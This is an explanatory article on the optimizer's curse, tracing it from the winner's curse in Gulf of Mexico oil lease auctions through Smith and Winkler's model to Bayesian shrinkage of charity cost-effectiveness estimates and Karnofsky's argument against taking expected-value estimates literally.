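# The optimizer's curse in charity cost-effectiveness estimates

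## Why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. It affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the top one, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). Members of the effective altruism movement, who use evidence and calculation to look for the most effective ways to help others, have since argued about it.

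That search relies heavily on estimates of cost-effectiveness, or how much good a charity does per dollar. The unit may be lives saved per million dollars, or a multiple of the value of giving the same money to poor households as cash. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities and recommends a few to donors, is the best-known source of these estimates. A reader's comment on *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), an essay by the blogger titotal, quoted GiveWell's position that cost-effectiveness is "the single most important input" in its evaluation of a programme's impact, although the estimates have many limitations.

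The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero before anyone selects among the estimates. The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers scatters around its mean. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases chosen for their extreme measurements to be closer to the average when measured again. For example, the pupils with the best marks on one test will usually do a little worse on the next, because some of them were lucky the first time.

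### Oil leases and the winner's curse

Oil companies ran into the problem decades before charity evaluators did. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining, later part of Atlantic Richfield, won nearly everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. It had overbid, and its budget suffered for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department, told the story to AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. In the company's first attempt to correct the problem, geologists, geophysicists and bidding analysts each lowered the figures without knowing the others were doing the same, and Atlantic bought nothing at the next sale.

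Capen and two colleagues, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, eventually used simulated auctions to work out the problem, and published their explanation in 1971. The government sold the leases by sealed bid, and the highest bidder paid what it had offered. A tract holds the same oil whoever drills it, but before drilling nobody knows how much, and the companies' estimates vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid highest. So a company whose estimates are right on average across all the tracts it bids on will still have overestimated the tracts it wins. This is the winner's curse, and *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supports the engineers' hypothesis with a formal model. Atlantic responded by bidding about 30 percent of what it thought a lease was worth, adjusting for competition and uncertainty.

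The economist Richard Thaler reviews the three engineers' evidence in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). They wrote that since 1950 the Gulf had paid the industry "something less than the local credit union". Among serious competitors for the same tract, the highest bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 77 percent of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. These gaps show how widely the estimates varied, though Thaler concedes that they don't prove anyone bid irrationally.

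Many economists doubted that oil companies had fallen victim to the winner's curse. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, explains that the claim implies large firms made the same expensive mistake year after year. A simpler explanation was that an oil company might publicise the claim to persuade its rivals to bid less, so that it could get its own leases more cheaply. Capen's recollections give this suspicion some support. He said that Atlantic's head of research recognised publication as "legalized collusion".

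Studies of the leases' later returns disagree about whether firms lost money. Thaler cites a study by Walter Mead and colleagues of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969, which found an average loss of $192,128 per lease at a discount rate of 12.5 percent. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, examined much the same sales with a 5 percent real rate and other assumptions, and found that the firms had made money overall. Their figures still show an effect of selection. Firms earned an average of $1.63 million (in 1972 dollars) on each tract they won, but would have averaged $3.76 million if they had won every tract they bid on at the price they offered. Profits were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders, though Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau note that firms may not have known how many rivals they faced.

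Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, judged the bidders more favorably. On leases sold from 1954 to 1970, the average winning bid was $6.2 million (in 1982 dollars), and the winner's average profit was $4.3 million. Most large firms bid as though they knew that winning meant their own estimate was probably too high. Texaco was an exception, and there was some overbidding on the less competitive tracts. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* reports similar evidence from a sale with great uncertainty, in which individual firms bid less when they had more rivals.

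Bidders do worse in laboratory experiments, at least when they are new to bidding. In an experiment that both Thaler and Kagel describe, business students bid for jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8. Their estimates of the value averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth and loses money. In the milder version, the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, but the winner may still make a profit. Economists argue mostly about whether experienced firms failed to allow for the effect. It is much harder to dispute that the estimates behind winning bids tend to be too high, and this is the part that applies to charities.

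### One decision maker is enough

Smith and Winkler's contribution was to describe the problem without an auction. In an auction, the competing estimates belong to different firms, but in their version one person has an estimate for every option and chooses the option with the highest. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whose own paper a year later overlapped a good deal with theirs, writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that theirs is the better of the two.

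Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the value an analyst would find for an option with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real analysis might cost $50,000 when a complete one would cost millions, so its estimate contains error. The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value.

Their simplest case has three options, each worth exactly 0. Each estimate is unbiased, so it averages 0, and its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so choosing that option leads to an expected disappointment of 0.85. If the standard deviation is 100 lives instead of 1, the expected disappointment is 85 lives.

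Errors that average zero across all the options can still average above zero for the option chosen. A smaller example, adapted from one in the same paper, shows why. Suppose two options are each worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. The four equally likely combinations are both high, both low, and two with one of each. In three of the four, at least one estimate is high, and the decision maker picks an option with a high estimate. She picks an underestimated option only when both estimates are low. The average error on her pick is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4, or half a unit too high. The errors still average zero across both options, but in the mixed cases she always turns down the option with the low estimate.

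More options make the disappointment worse, because each one adds another chance of a large lucky error. With independent errors, the probability that the highest of n estimates falls below some level is the probability that a single estimate does, raised to the power n. For three options with a true value of zero, the chance that all three estimates come out below zero is ½ × ½ × ½, so the pick looks better than it is seven times in eight. The expected disappointment keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly. In units of the error's standard deviation, it is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

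None of this depends on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short general proof that compares the option with the highest estimate (the pick) with the option that is truly best:

estimate of pick − true value of pick ≥ estimate of pick − true value of best ≥ estimate of best − true value of best

Disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. The truly best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one, and its estimate is no higher, so the disappointment is at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate (the estimate minus the true value). Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so this error averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The average disappointment therefore cannot be negative.

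### When the options really differ

Three equal options are the worst case, since there is no best one to find. Smith and Winkler therefore also spread the true values out, to −Δ, 0 and +Δ, while keeping the error's standard deviation at 1. Here the published paper needs care. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* it, reported that a mistake in their simulation had made the disappointment look much too small. At a separation of 1.0 the paper has 0.22 and the right figure is 0.54. The wrong numbers still circulate, and Ben-Haim's lecture notes reproduce them from the original page. These are the corrected ones:

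| Separation (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

So the curse fades as the real differences grow relative to the errors, but more slowly than the paper suggested. At a separation of 1.0, the decision maker picks the best option nearly three times in four but should still expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by about half a standard deviation. This is partly because the best option loses its place mainly when its own estimate is too low, so the estimates that put it on top tend to be too high.

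### A simulated charity evaluator

titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), moved the problem to charities by simulating an evaluator who ranks 30 of them by lives saved per million dollars. Unlike Smith and Winkler's examples, this model also draws the true values at random, from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives (the true spread). The errors have a standard deviation of their own, the error spread. With an error spread of 50, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25 percent.

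In March 2026 titotal followed this with six experiments, most of them using an error spread of 200. The experiments use a toy model, as titotal says repeatedly, and the results depend on the spreads chosen. The spread of 200 is very loosely based on the uncertainty around a deworming programme. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500. Read as a 95 percent interval, that range would imply an error spread of only about 40.

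At an error spread of 200, the top-ranked charity really saves about 85 lives per million dollars, and its estimate is about 350 too high. At a spread of 50, the top-ranked charity saves 181. Noise therefore leads the evaluator to a worse charity as well as inflating her expectations. titotal calculates what better research would be worth to a donor with $100 million in this imaginary world. At 181 lives per million, $47 million saves as many people as $100 million would at 85, so the donor could spend up to $53 million on reducing the error without saving fewer people.

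Lowering every estimate by the same amount is a poor defence. In an example where the best charity really saves around 200 lives, the evaluator must lower every estimate by about 350 lives to cancel the overestimate at the top, and she will then underestimate any given charity about 95 percent of the time. She will also fund the same charity, because a uniform markdown doesn't change the ranking. Smith and Winkler's remedy makes larger corrections to noisier estimates, which matters when the quality of evidence varies. When titotal varied the error spread from 1 to 200 across the 30 charities, the top places went disproportionately to the most uncertain ones. The median winner had an estimate of 321 lives and a true value of 111.

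Errors that several estimates share contribute less to the curse. If an evaluator gets the malaria rate in Uganda wrong, her figures for a bednet charity and a vaccine charity will both be off. In the extreme case where every estimate is wrong by the same amount, the ranking is right and the curse disappears, even though all the numbers may be badly mistaken. In Smith and Winkler's high-or-low example, perfectly correlated errors bring the average error in the chosen option's estimate to zero. titotal thinks such strong correlation is unlikely in practice, since malaria vaccines and cash transfers have little in common.

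The distribution of the true values also matters. Skewing it to the right, so that few charities do harm, changed little. Giving it very long tails, so that a handful of charities are enormously better than the rest, shrank the curse until estimates matched reality fairly well. This is another case of the separation effect, because the best charity is so far ahead that ordinary errors can't displace it. Long tails in the errors should make the curse worse. The claim that some charities are vastly better than others should therefore reassure donors only to the extent that extreme estimates reflect real differences between charities rather than errors.

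When titotal divided the budget equally among the top few charities, the overestimate shrank, because luck inflates the second and third highest estimates less than the highest. But the number of lives saved also fell, and the best policy in the standard model was still to fund the top charity alone. The same was true when the spread of errors varied from charity to charity. A small portfolio did better in a case designed to favour it, where one charity's estimate was ten times as uncertain as the others and the evaluator didn't know this.

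## How shrinking estimates toward a prior corrects the error

Smith and Winkler's remedy starts with a prior, the distribution of values an evaluator considers plausible for a charity before seeing its estimate. The evaluator then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to combine the prior with the estimate. This gives a posterior, the distribution of plausible values after seeing the estimate. She ranks the charities by their posterior means instead of their raw estimates. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler describe this as "disciplined skepticism".

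If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean:

adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + (error spread / true spread)²)

The shrinkage factor α is the weight given to the estimate. It is 1 if the estimate contains no error, one half if the errors vary as much as the true values, and close to 0 if the errors vary far more.

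Suppose titotal's imaginary evaluator, again with a prior mean of 0 and a true spread of 100 lives per million dollars, compares two charities. Charity A has good evidence behind it, with an estimate of 250 lives and an error spread of 50. Its α is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so its adjusted value is 200. Charity B is speculative, with an estimate of 600 and an error spread of 200. Its α is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, so its adjusted value is 120. A now ranks above B, even though B's original estimate was more than twice as high.

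The spreads are squared because the true values and the errors vary independently, so their squared spreads add up to the squared spread of the estimates. Among charities like A, the true values contribute 100² = 10,000 and the errors contribute 50² = 2,500, so on average four-fifths of an estimate's distance from the prior mean is real. Among charities like B, the true values still contribute 10,000 but the errors contribute 40,000, so only a fifth is real.

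With bell curves, the most likely split of B's estimate is 120 real lives and an error of 480, because it has the smallest sum of squared deviations, measured in standard deviations (1.2² + 2.4² = 7.2). A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggested instead that the true value and the error each lie the same number of standard deviations from their means. That would give 200 real lives and an error of 400, which corrects too little and has a larger sum (2² + 2² = 8).

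A has the higher adjusted value, but both values are still uncertain. The posterior standard deviation is about 45 lives for A and 89 for B, which leaves roughly a one in five chance that B is actually the better charity.

### Why the adjusted ranking doesn't disappoint

Another commenter on the same post objected that the adjustment only produces a new set of estimates, and that choosing the highest of those should bring the same problem back.

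Adjusted values are unbiased in a different sense from raw estimates. Raw estimates are unbiased for a given true value. With an error spread of 50, the raw estimates for charities that really save 200 lives average 200. But charities with a raw estimate of 250 also save 200 lives on average, so that estimate is 50 too high. A donor knows the estimates but not the true values, so she needs values that are right on average for a given estimate. Shrinkage provides these by lowering an estimate of 250 to 200, but it also lowers the average for charities that really save 200 lives to 160.

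A charity's posterior mean is its average true value given all 30 estimates. Those estimates already determine which charity ranks first, so learning the winner gives the evaluator no new information. The winner's average true value is therefore still its posterior mean, and the expected disappointment is zero. With raw estimates, however, ranking first is evidence that the error was in the charity's favor, and the estimate has not been corrected for that.

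*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof along these lines. It also proves a result about whether the adjusted ranking leads to better choices, a question Smith and Winkler didn't explicitly address. For any set of estimates, the charity with the highest posterior mean has an average true value at least as high as the charity with the highest raw estimate. So the adjusted ranking can't do worse on average, and it does better if the two methods sometimes pick charities with different posterior means.

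Both proofs require the prior to match the real distribution of values. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains why using the case of a very wide prior, which leaves α close to 1 and makes ranking by posterior means almost the same as ranking by raw estimates. The guarantee against disappointment then applies only if the true values really are that widely scattered. If they are, ordinary errors rarely put the wrong charity on top. An evaluator who picks a wide prior because she feels ignorant, when charities are in fact fairly similar, will correct too little. If she assumes a spread of 200 when the true spread is 100, she will give charity B an adjusted value of 300 instead of 120.

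A mistake about the prior mean also causes a larger error when the estimate is noisy, because the adjusted value then depends more on the prior. If charities save 50 lives on average instead of 0, A's adjusted value rises from 200 to 210, while B's rises from 120 to 160. The prior mean would have to exceed about 133 for B to rank above A again.

### When the correction changes the choice

Muehlhauser (2011) presented the method on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making, and readers asked whether it would ever change a decision. A donor who wants to fund the best charity may not care if its estimate is inflated, as long as the ranking is right.

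If every charity has the same error spread and the same prior, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, because each estimate keeps the same fraction, α, of its distance from the prior mean. But a donor often needs the number as well. Suppose the top estimate is 250 lives, the prior mean is zero and α is 0.8, and she could instead spend the money on something she knows will save 220. Shrinking lowers the charity's estimate to 200, which makes the alternative the better choice.

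When some estimates have larger errors than others, shrinking them can change their ranking. One LessWrong reader illustrated this with boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first box had a label of 50 and almost no error. The other nine had large errors and labels from 36 to 60. The box labelled 60 looked best, but all nine held 45 coins. Another reader fairly objected that anyone who didn't know the nine boxes were alike should still choose the 60, since no one can tell from the labels alone how much the contents vary. The first reader then proposed a better version, in which the contents average 50 coins with a spread of 10, and the errors have a spread of 5 for some boxes and 25 for others. By Smith and Winkler's formula, a box from the first group labelled 60 should hold about 58 coins, while a box from the second labelled 80 should hold only 54.

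In February 2026, titotal ran the same kind of comparison with 15 well-evidenced charities and 15 speculative ones. Both groups had a prior mean of 0 and a true spread of 100, but the error spread was 50 for the well-evidenced charities and 200 for the speculative ones. Over ten thousand runs, an evaluator who followed the raw estimates picked a speculative charity 93 percent of the time. In about 70 percent of runs, the top-ranked charity in the group she didn't choose was actually better. She would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative charities.

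After titotal applied the shrinkage formula, the evaluator picked a well-evidenced charity 90 percent of the time and chose the right group 75 percent of the time. She also saved more lives on average than she would have by always funding the top well-evidenced charity. A speculative charity can still rank first after the adjustment, but its estimate has to be four times as high.

The highest of 15 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. With true variation and error combined, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 112 in the well-evidenced group and 224 in the speculative one. The top estimates therefore average about 194 and 388 lives. Multiplying by the shrinkage factors of 0.8 and 0.2 gives average true values of about 155 and 78, so the speculative front-runner is about half as good as the well-evidenced one, even though its estimate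 is twice as high.

The result depends on the two groups having the same true mean and spread. Better evidence doesn't make a charity more effective. As titotal points out, someone can be extremely certain that buying themselves an Xbox will save no lives. In this simulation, good evidence helps only because it makes the best charities in a group easier to find.

If the true values of speculative charities also vary more, their estimates should be shrunk less, because α depends only on the ratio of the two spreads. Raising their true spread from 100 to 150 increases charity B's α to 0.36 and its adjusted value to 216, slightly above A's 200. At a true spread of 400, B would have the same α as A and an adjusted value of 480. An advocate of speculative giving can therefore accept Smith and Winkler's mathematics and still prefer B. The remaining disagreement is about how widely the true values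 vary, which is hard to observe.

### Where the prior comes from

In his lecture notes, Ben-Haim summarises the method and then raises the problem of where to get the prior and the probability distribution of the errors. A LessWrong reader had a related worry, that any prior would come from the same process that produced the estimates.

A hierarchical model treats the true values as draws from one distribution whose mean and spread are unknown, and estimates both from the whole set of options. Suppose 30 charities have estimates with a spread of 112 lives, and the evaluator knows that the error spread is 50. Subtracting the square of the error spread from the square of the estimates' spread (about 12,500 − 2,500) leaves 10,000, which implies that the true values have a spread of about 100. The average of the estimates helps to estimate the prior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed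 Optimizer* describes Smith and Winkler's version, in which estimates shrink toward a weighted average of the evaluator's own prior mean and the mean of the estimates.

Andrew Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently used hierarchical Bayesian methods on a related problem in 2007. Gelman explains in his July 2026 note, *The optimizer's curse*, that they were evaluating a decision tree with many branches, each ending in a choice between two options. Picking the option with the higher estimate on each branch makes sense, but averaging the chosen options' estimates will overvalue the tree. A foundation would face this version of the problem if it chose the option with the highest estimate in each of several fields and then combined those estimates to predict its total impact.

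The hierarchical method still requires the evaluator to know the error spread, because she sees only the estimates, whose scatter combines real differences between charities with estimation errors. If she thinks the error spread in the example is 80 instead of 50, the same 30 estimates imply a true spread of about 78 and an α of 0.49. Charity A's estimate of 250 then shrinks to about 122 instead of 200.

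The simple formula also treats each charity separately, even when several charities share errors. titotal notes that an evaluator who ignores this correlation will overcorrect. Suppose A's error spread of 50 consists of a shared part with a spread of 40 and an independent part with a spread of 30 (40² + 30² = 50²), and that the other charities' errors have the same make-up. The shared part doesn't affect the ranking, so only the spread of 30 matters when comparing charities, and the right α is about 0.92. A gap of 100 lives between two estimates should therefore shrink to about 92, but the simple formula would shrink it to 80.

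The formula also assumes a bell curve, which is why α is constant. A very high estimate should shrink less if the true values have long tails, and more if the errors do. A LessWrong reader imagined a set of estimates mostly near 0.05, with a few at 0.5 or 5.0, in a field where people sometimes misplace a decimal point. The best response might be to pull the outliers almost back to 0.05. A higher estimate can then end up with a lower adjusted value, so the correction can change the ranking even if every estimate is equally error-prone.

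Long tails in the true values offer little protection against the optimizer's curse if errors span several orders of magnitude. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulates a researcher who ranks 100 imaginary threats by their estimated probability of wiping out humanity. The true probabilities had long tails, but about a third of the estimates were wrong by a factor of more than 100. The estimate for the top-ranked threat was typically about 60,000 times too high. titotal calls this figure highly uncertain, but in most variations of the simulation the estimate was still at least ten times too high.

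A company that runs many experiments is in a much better position to choose a prior and test it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for online experiments at Meta. Meta uses the same experiments to choose which product changes to launch and to measure their effects, which causes the optimizer's curse. The basic version of the method uses the formula above with one prior for all experiments. The hybrid version lets the width of the prior vary between experiments, which in effect gives the prior longer tails.

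In simulations, the basic version did best if its prior was correct. The hybrid version held up better if the prior had the wrong mean or the true effects had long tails, and it beat the raw results in every setting. Mudd and colleagues then compared the adjusted results of 167 real experiments with replications of those experiments. The basic version reduced the average error by about 12 percent and the hybrid by about 21 percent.

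Shrinkage alone is not always enough. If each experiment tests a different change, a good prior accounts for the selection. But if a firm tests one change many times and looks only at the successful runs, it needs a separate correction. Charity evaluators face a similar problem if researchers publish only the favourable trials of a programme.

Evaluators have few replications to learn from. GiveWell concedes in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its approach to the optimizer's curse is correct. To find out, it would have to compare its best guesses with true values, which it typically doesn't observe. titotal adds that good data on true effects tends to exist where uncertainty was already low. A track record from those programmes would reveal little about the errors in speculative estimates, which need the most shrinkage.

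Ben-Haim describes an alternative that needs no prior. The evaluator sets a minimum acceptable result and prefers the option whose estimate could be too high by the most, relative to its uncertainty, and still meet that minimum. With a minimum of 100 lives, charity A's estimate could be too high by three times its error spread and B's by only two and a half times, so the evaluator prefers A. With a minimum of 200, the figures are one for A and two for B, so the evaluator prefers B. The choice of minimum matters as much in this method as the choice of prior does in shrinking estimates, and the method doesn't aim to save the most lives on average.

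*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that a second, independent estimate of each charity also removes the disappointment, without a prior. The evaluator chooses a charity using the first set of estimates and predicts its results using the second. The errors in the second set did not affect the choice, so they still average zero for the chosen charity. However, she chooses using only part of her evidence.

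Follow-up research on the leading charities also corrects part of the error. If the evaluator's prior is right, a new unbiased study of charity B should give an estimate of about 120 lives on average, not 600. Combining the two studies reduces the error spread, so the combined estimate needs less shrinkage. If she keeps using the original α of 0.2, she will correct for the same luck twice.

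## Karnofsky's argument against taking expected values literally

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied the same mathematics to charity in August 2011. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he opposes what he calls the "explicit expected-value" approach. A donor using this approach combines several rough guesses about a programme and treats the result as its expected value, because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. She then gives to whichever programme scores highest. Karnofsky argues that she should instead move a surprisingly high estimate down toward what she would have expected beforehand, and a surprisingly low one up. He doesn't mention the optimizer's curse, and his correction applies even if she has heard of only one charity and has nothing to rank it against.

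One of his examples came from Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. In 2010 Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) argued on its behalf for Deworm the World, which supports treatment for parasitic worms in Kenya and India. A published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). The charity spent about 74 percent of its money on this work. Crouch reasoned that even if the rest achieved nothing, the cost would be only $4.60, slightly lower than the most optimistic figure for treating tuberculosis. He concluded that donors could give without investigating further, but his calculation assumed that the $3.40 estimate was correct. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* mentions "major problems" that GiveWell staff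 soon found in a prominent source of such estimates.

Karnofsky had also met many people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support. They argued that humanity's survival is worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

He thought this way of reasoning conflicted with common sense. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that the same $1,000 would save two lives if spent on medical research. Under the explicit approach, she should let the child drown. The approach also gives charities a reason to announce ambitious programmes and disclose nothing about their progress, since details could only lower the estimate.

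### From beer ratings to charities

Karnofsky's simplest illustration is a choice between two restaurants. One has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second, but ranking by average puts the first on top. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, avoided this problem by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average rating of 3.66. For a beer with v reviews averaging R:

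adjusted rating = (v × R + 10 × 3.66) / (v + 10)

The same formula would give the restaurants 3.97 and 4.70 stars.

The weight on the real reviews, v / (v + 10), is a shrinkage factor. Ten is the right number of extra reviews if the standard deviation of individual reviews of a beer is about 3.2 times that of the true ratings of different beers (3.2² is about 10). Karnofsky saw no formal justification for choosing ten over one or 100, although a site with millions of reviews could estimate both standard deviations from its own data. He recalled that the site once used a higher number, and that little-known beers overtook the mainstream ones when it lowered the number.

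A charity's cost-effectiveness estimate has no review count to indicate how reliable it is. Karnofsky therefore asked Dario Amodei to work out the adjustment for a prior and an error that are both normally distributed, which gave the same shrinkage formula that Smith and Winkler use. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1, so the estimate barely moves it from the prior mean.

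One reader of GiveWell's post on LessWrong objected that in such an example the prior and the evidence can't both be right. With both spreads at 1, an estimate of 10 or more would occur less than once in a trillion times. Anyone who saw one should suspect that they had chosen the wrong prior or underestimated the error, instead of settling on 5. Another reader considered the numbers an artificial illustration, which seems fair, but the objection matters for real charities with astonishing estimates.

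Independent evidence can make up for the noise in a single estimate. If 100 unrelated analyses each gave 10 with an error spread of 10, their average would have an error spread of 1, and the adjusted value would rise from 0.1 to 5. It would rise much less if the analyses shared the same mistakes. Karnofsky therefore puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

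### Pascal's mugging

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets the money. He offers no evidence. However unlikely the threat is, he can name a number of victims so large that paying him seems to have the higher expected value.

Some people try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless. If paying the mugger would supposedly do X units of good, this leaves 0.0001X, which still grows without limit as X grows. Karnofsky instead assumes the claim is so rough that its error spread is also X. With a prior mean of 0 and a true spread of 1, the shrinkage factor is 1 / (1 + X²), so the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). This peaks at one half when X is 1 and then falls. For a claim of one million units, the 99.99 percent discount leaves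 100 units, while Karnofsky's formula leaves about a millionth of a unit.

The result depends on the assumption that the error grows in step with the claim. Here are the adjusted values under three assumptions about the error spread:

| Claim (X) | Error spread = X | Error spread = √X | Error spread = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.9 |
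| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.0 | 9,901 |

With a fixed error spread, the mugger can win again by naming a larger number. If the error spread grows with the square root of the claim, the adjusted value levels off at 1. The adjusted value falls only if the spread grows faster than that.

Lewis (2014), in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, finds the falling value deeply implausible. It means that a donor choosing between estimates of 10 and 20 should prefer the 10. Oddly, the assumption also makes larger harms plausible as the claimed benefit grows. If the error spread equals the estimate, the estimate alone implies about a 16 percent chance that the true value is negative, however large the claimed benefit. (Lewis says 37 percent, which is too high for a bell curve.) Karnofsky conceded on LessWrong that his model doesn't describe reality perfectly, especially in extreme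 cases, but he expected a more sophisticated one to support the same broad conclusions.

Larger claims also still get higher estimates after shrinkage if both the true values and the errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Errors then multiply the true value, for example by ten, and shrinkage applies to the logarithm. If α is 0.2, a claim of 100 times the typical value shrinks to about 2.5 times (100^0.2), and a claim of 10,000 times shrinks to about 6.3. These corrections are severe, but the results are medians, and the means are higher because of the long right tail. If the true values have a spread of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) and the errors a spread of two, the means are about eight times as high as the medians.

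Karnofsky (2014) returned to the problem in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. He would gladly pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but he wouldn't pay a stranger who only claimed to offer it. In his view, the correct value of the stranger's offer could lie almost anywhere, so the claim should barely change what one already believes about giving money to strangers. He argues that this reasoning doesn't depend on bell curves. However, he works with medians, even though an expected value is a mean, because distributions with extremely long tails gave unrealistically high means. He maintains that the same points hold for means but doesn't demonstrate it.

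### Formulas against judgment

Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, agreed with much of the 2011 post and recognised the adjustment as a classic case of regression to the mean. But he thought Karnofsky had confused how to choose between options with how to estimate their value. In Ord's view, donors should still choose the option with the highest expected value, but they shouldn't calculate that value from raw data. Ord also argued that neither Pascal's mugging nor the real cost-effectiveness of health programmes follows a log-normal distribution. Some programmes do harm, which a log-normal distribution doesn't allow, and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness is effectively infinite.

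Ord said that Giving What We Can already made such adjustments informally. Karnofsky doubted this because the group's website described some charities as working on diseases whose treatment was "about 100 times more effective" than typical health programmes in poor countries. Its ranking of charities also seemed to follow the published estimates exactly. Ord replied that the group quoted raw numbers because it had not calculated any others.

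There was less disagreement on the main point than the post's title suggests. Karnofsky explained on LessWrong that he is risk-neutral in his giving, meaning that he aims to maximize the expected good he does, regardless of how certain the result is. He prefers solid evidence because of what he thinks weak evidence implies about expected value, not because he dislikes risk. He was open to formal adjustments in principle but had never seen one in the charity estimates he had examined. He believed a formal prior would leave out so much of what he knew that his intuition would often be more accurate.

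Amodei went further in the comments on the GiveWell post, where he accepted expected value as a goal but thought that writing down probabilities and payoffs was often a bad way to pursue it, like explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He meant his mathematics to show that raw estimates mislead, and he thought using it for precise calculations would be much harder.

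Jonah Sinick, another commenter, answered that the true values of philanthropic projects may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition is often insensitive to differences that large. A donor therefore needs some calculation to notice that one project does 1,000 times as much good as another. Sinick pointed out that GiveWell used a rough threshold of $1,000 per life saved. In 2013 another reader cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that simple formulas often predict better than experts. Karnofsky replied that Dawes's simple linear models are very different from explicit expected-value calculations, which can be complicated and rely on guesses for many inputs.

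### Choosing a reference class

A prior describes a group of comparable options, called a reference class, and people can reasonably disagree about which group to use. Karnofsky asks whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, all health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, though nobody knew the average for any of these groups.

David Barry, a commenter on the post, showed how much this matters. He started with a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this was better than 95 percent of charities in the field. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but for $260 if they span only a factor of ten. Barry later noticed that he had taken the $100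 estimate literally, when Karnofsky's argument was that it also needed adjusting toward the typical charity's cost.

Comparisons between causes are even harder. Michael Dickens, a donor who built a model for choosing among them, looked for a prior in a set of published health estimates. *On Priors* lists the problems with this set: it is small, covers only global health, includes only programmes that had attracted attention, and may be inaccurate. The estimates don't show how much good a typical project on animal welfare or extinction risk does.

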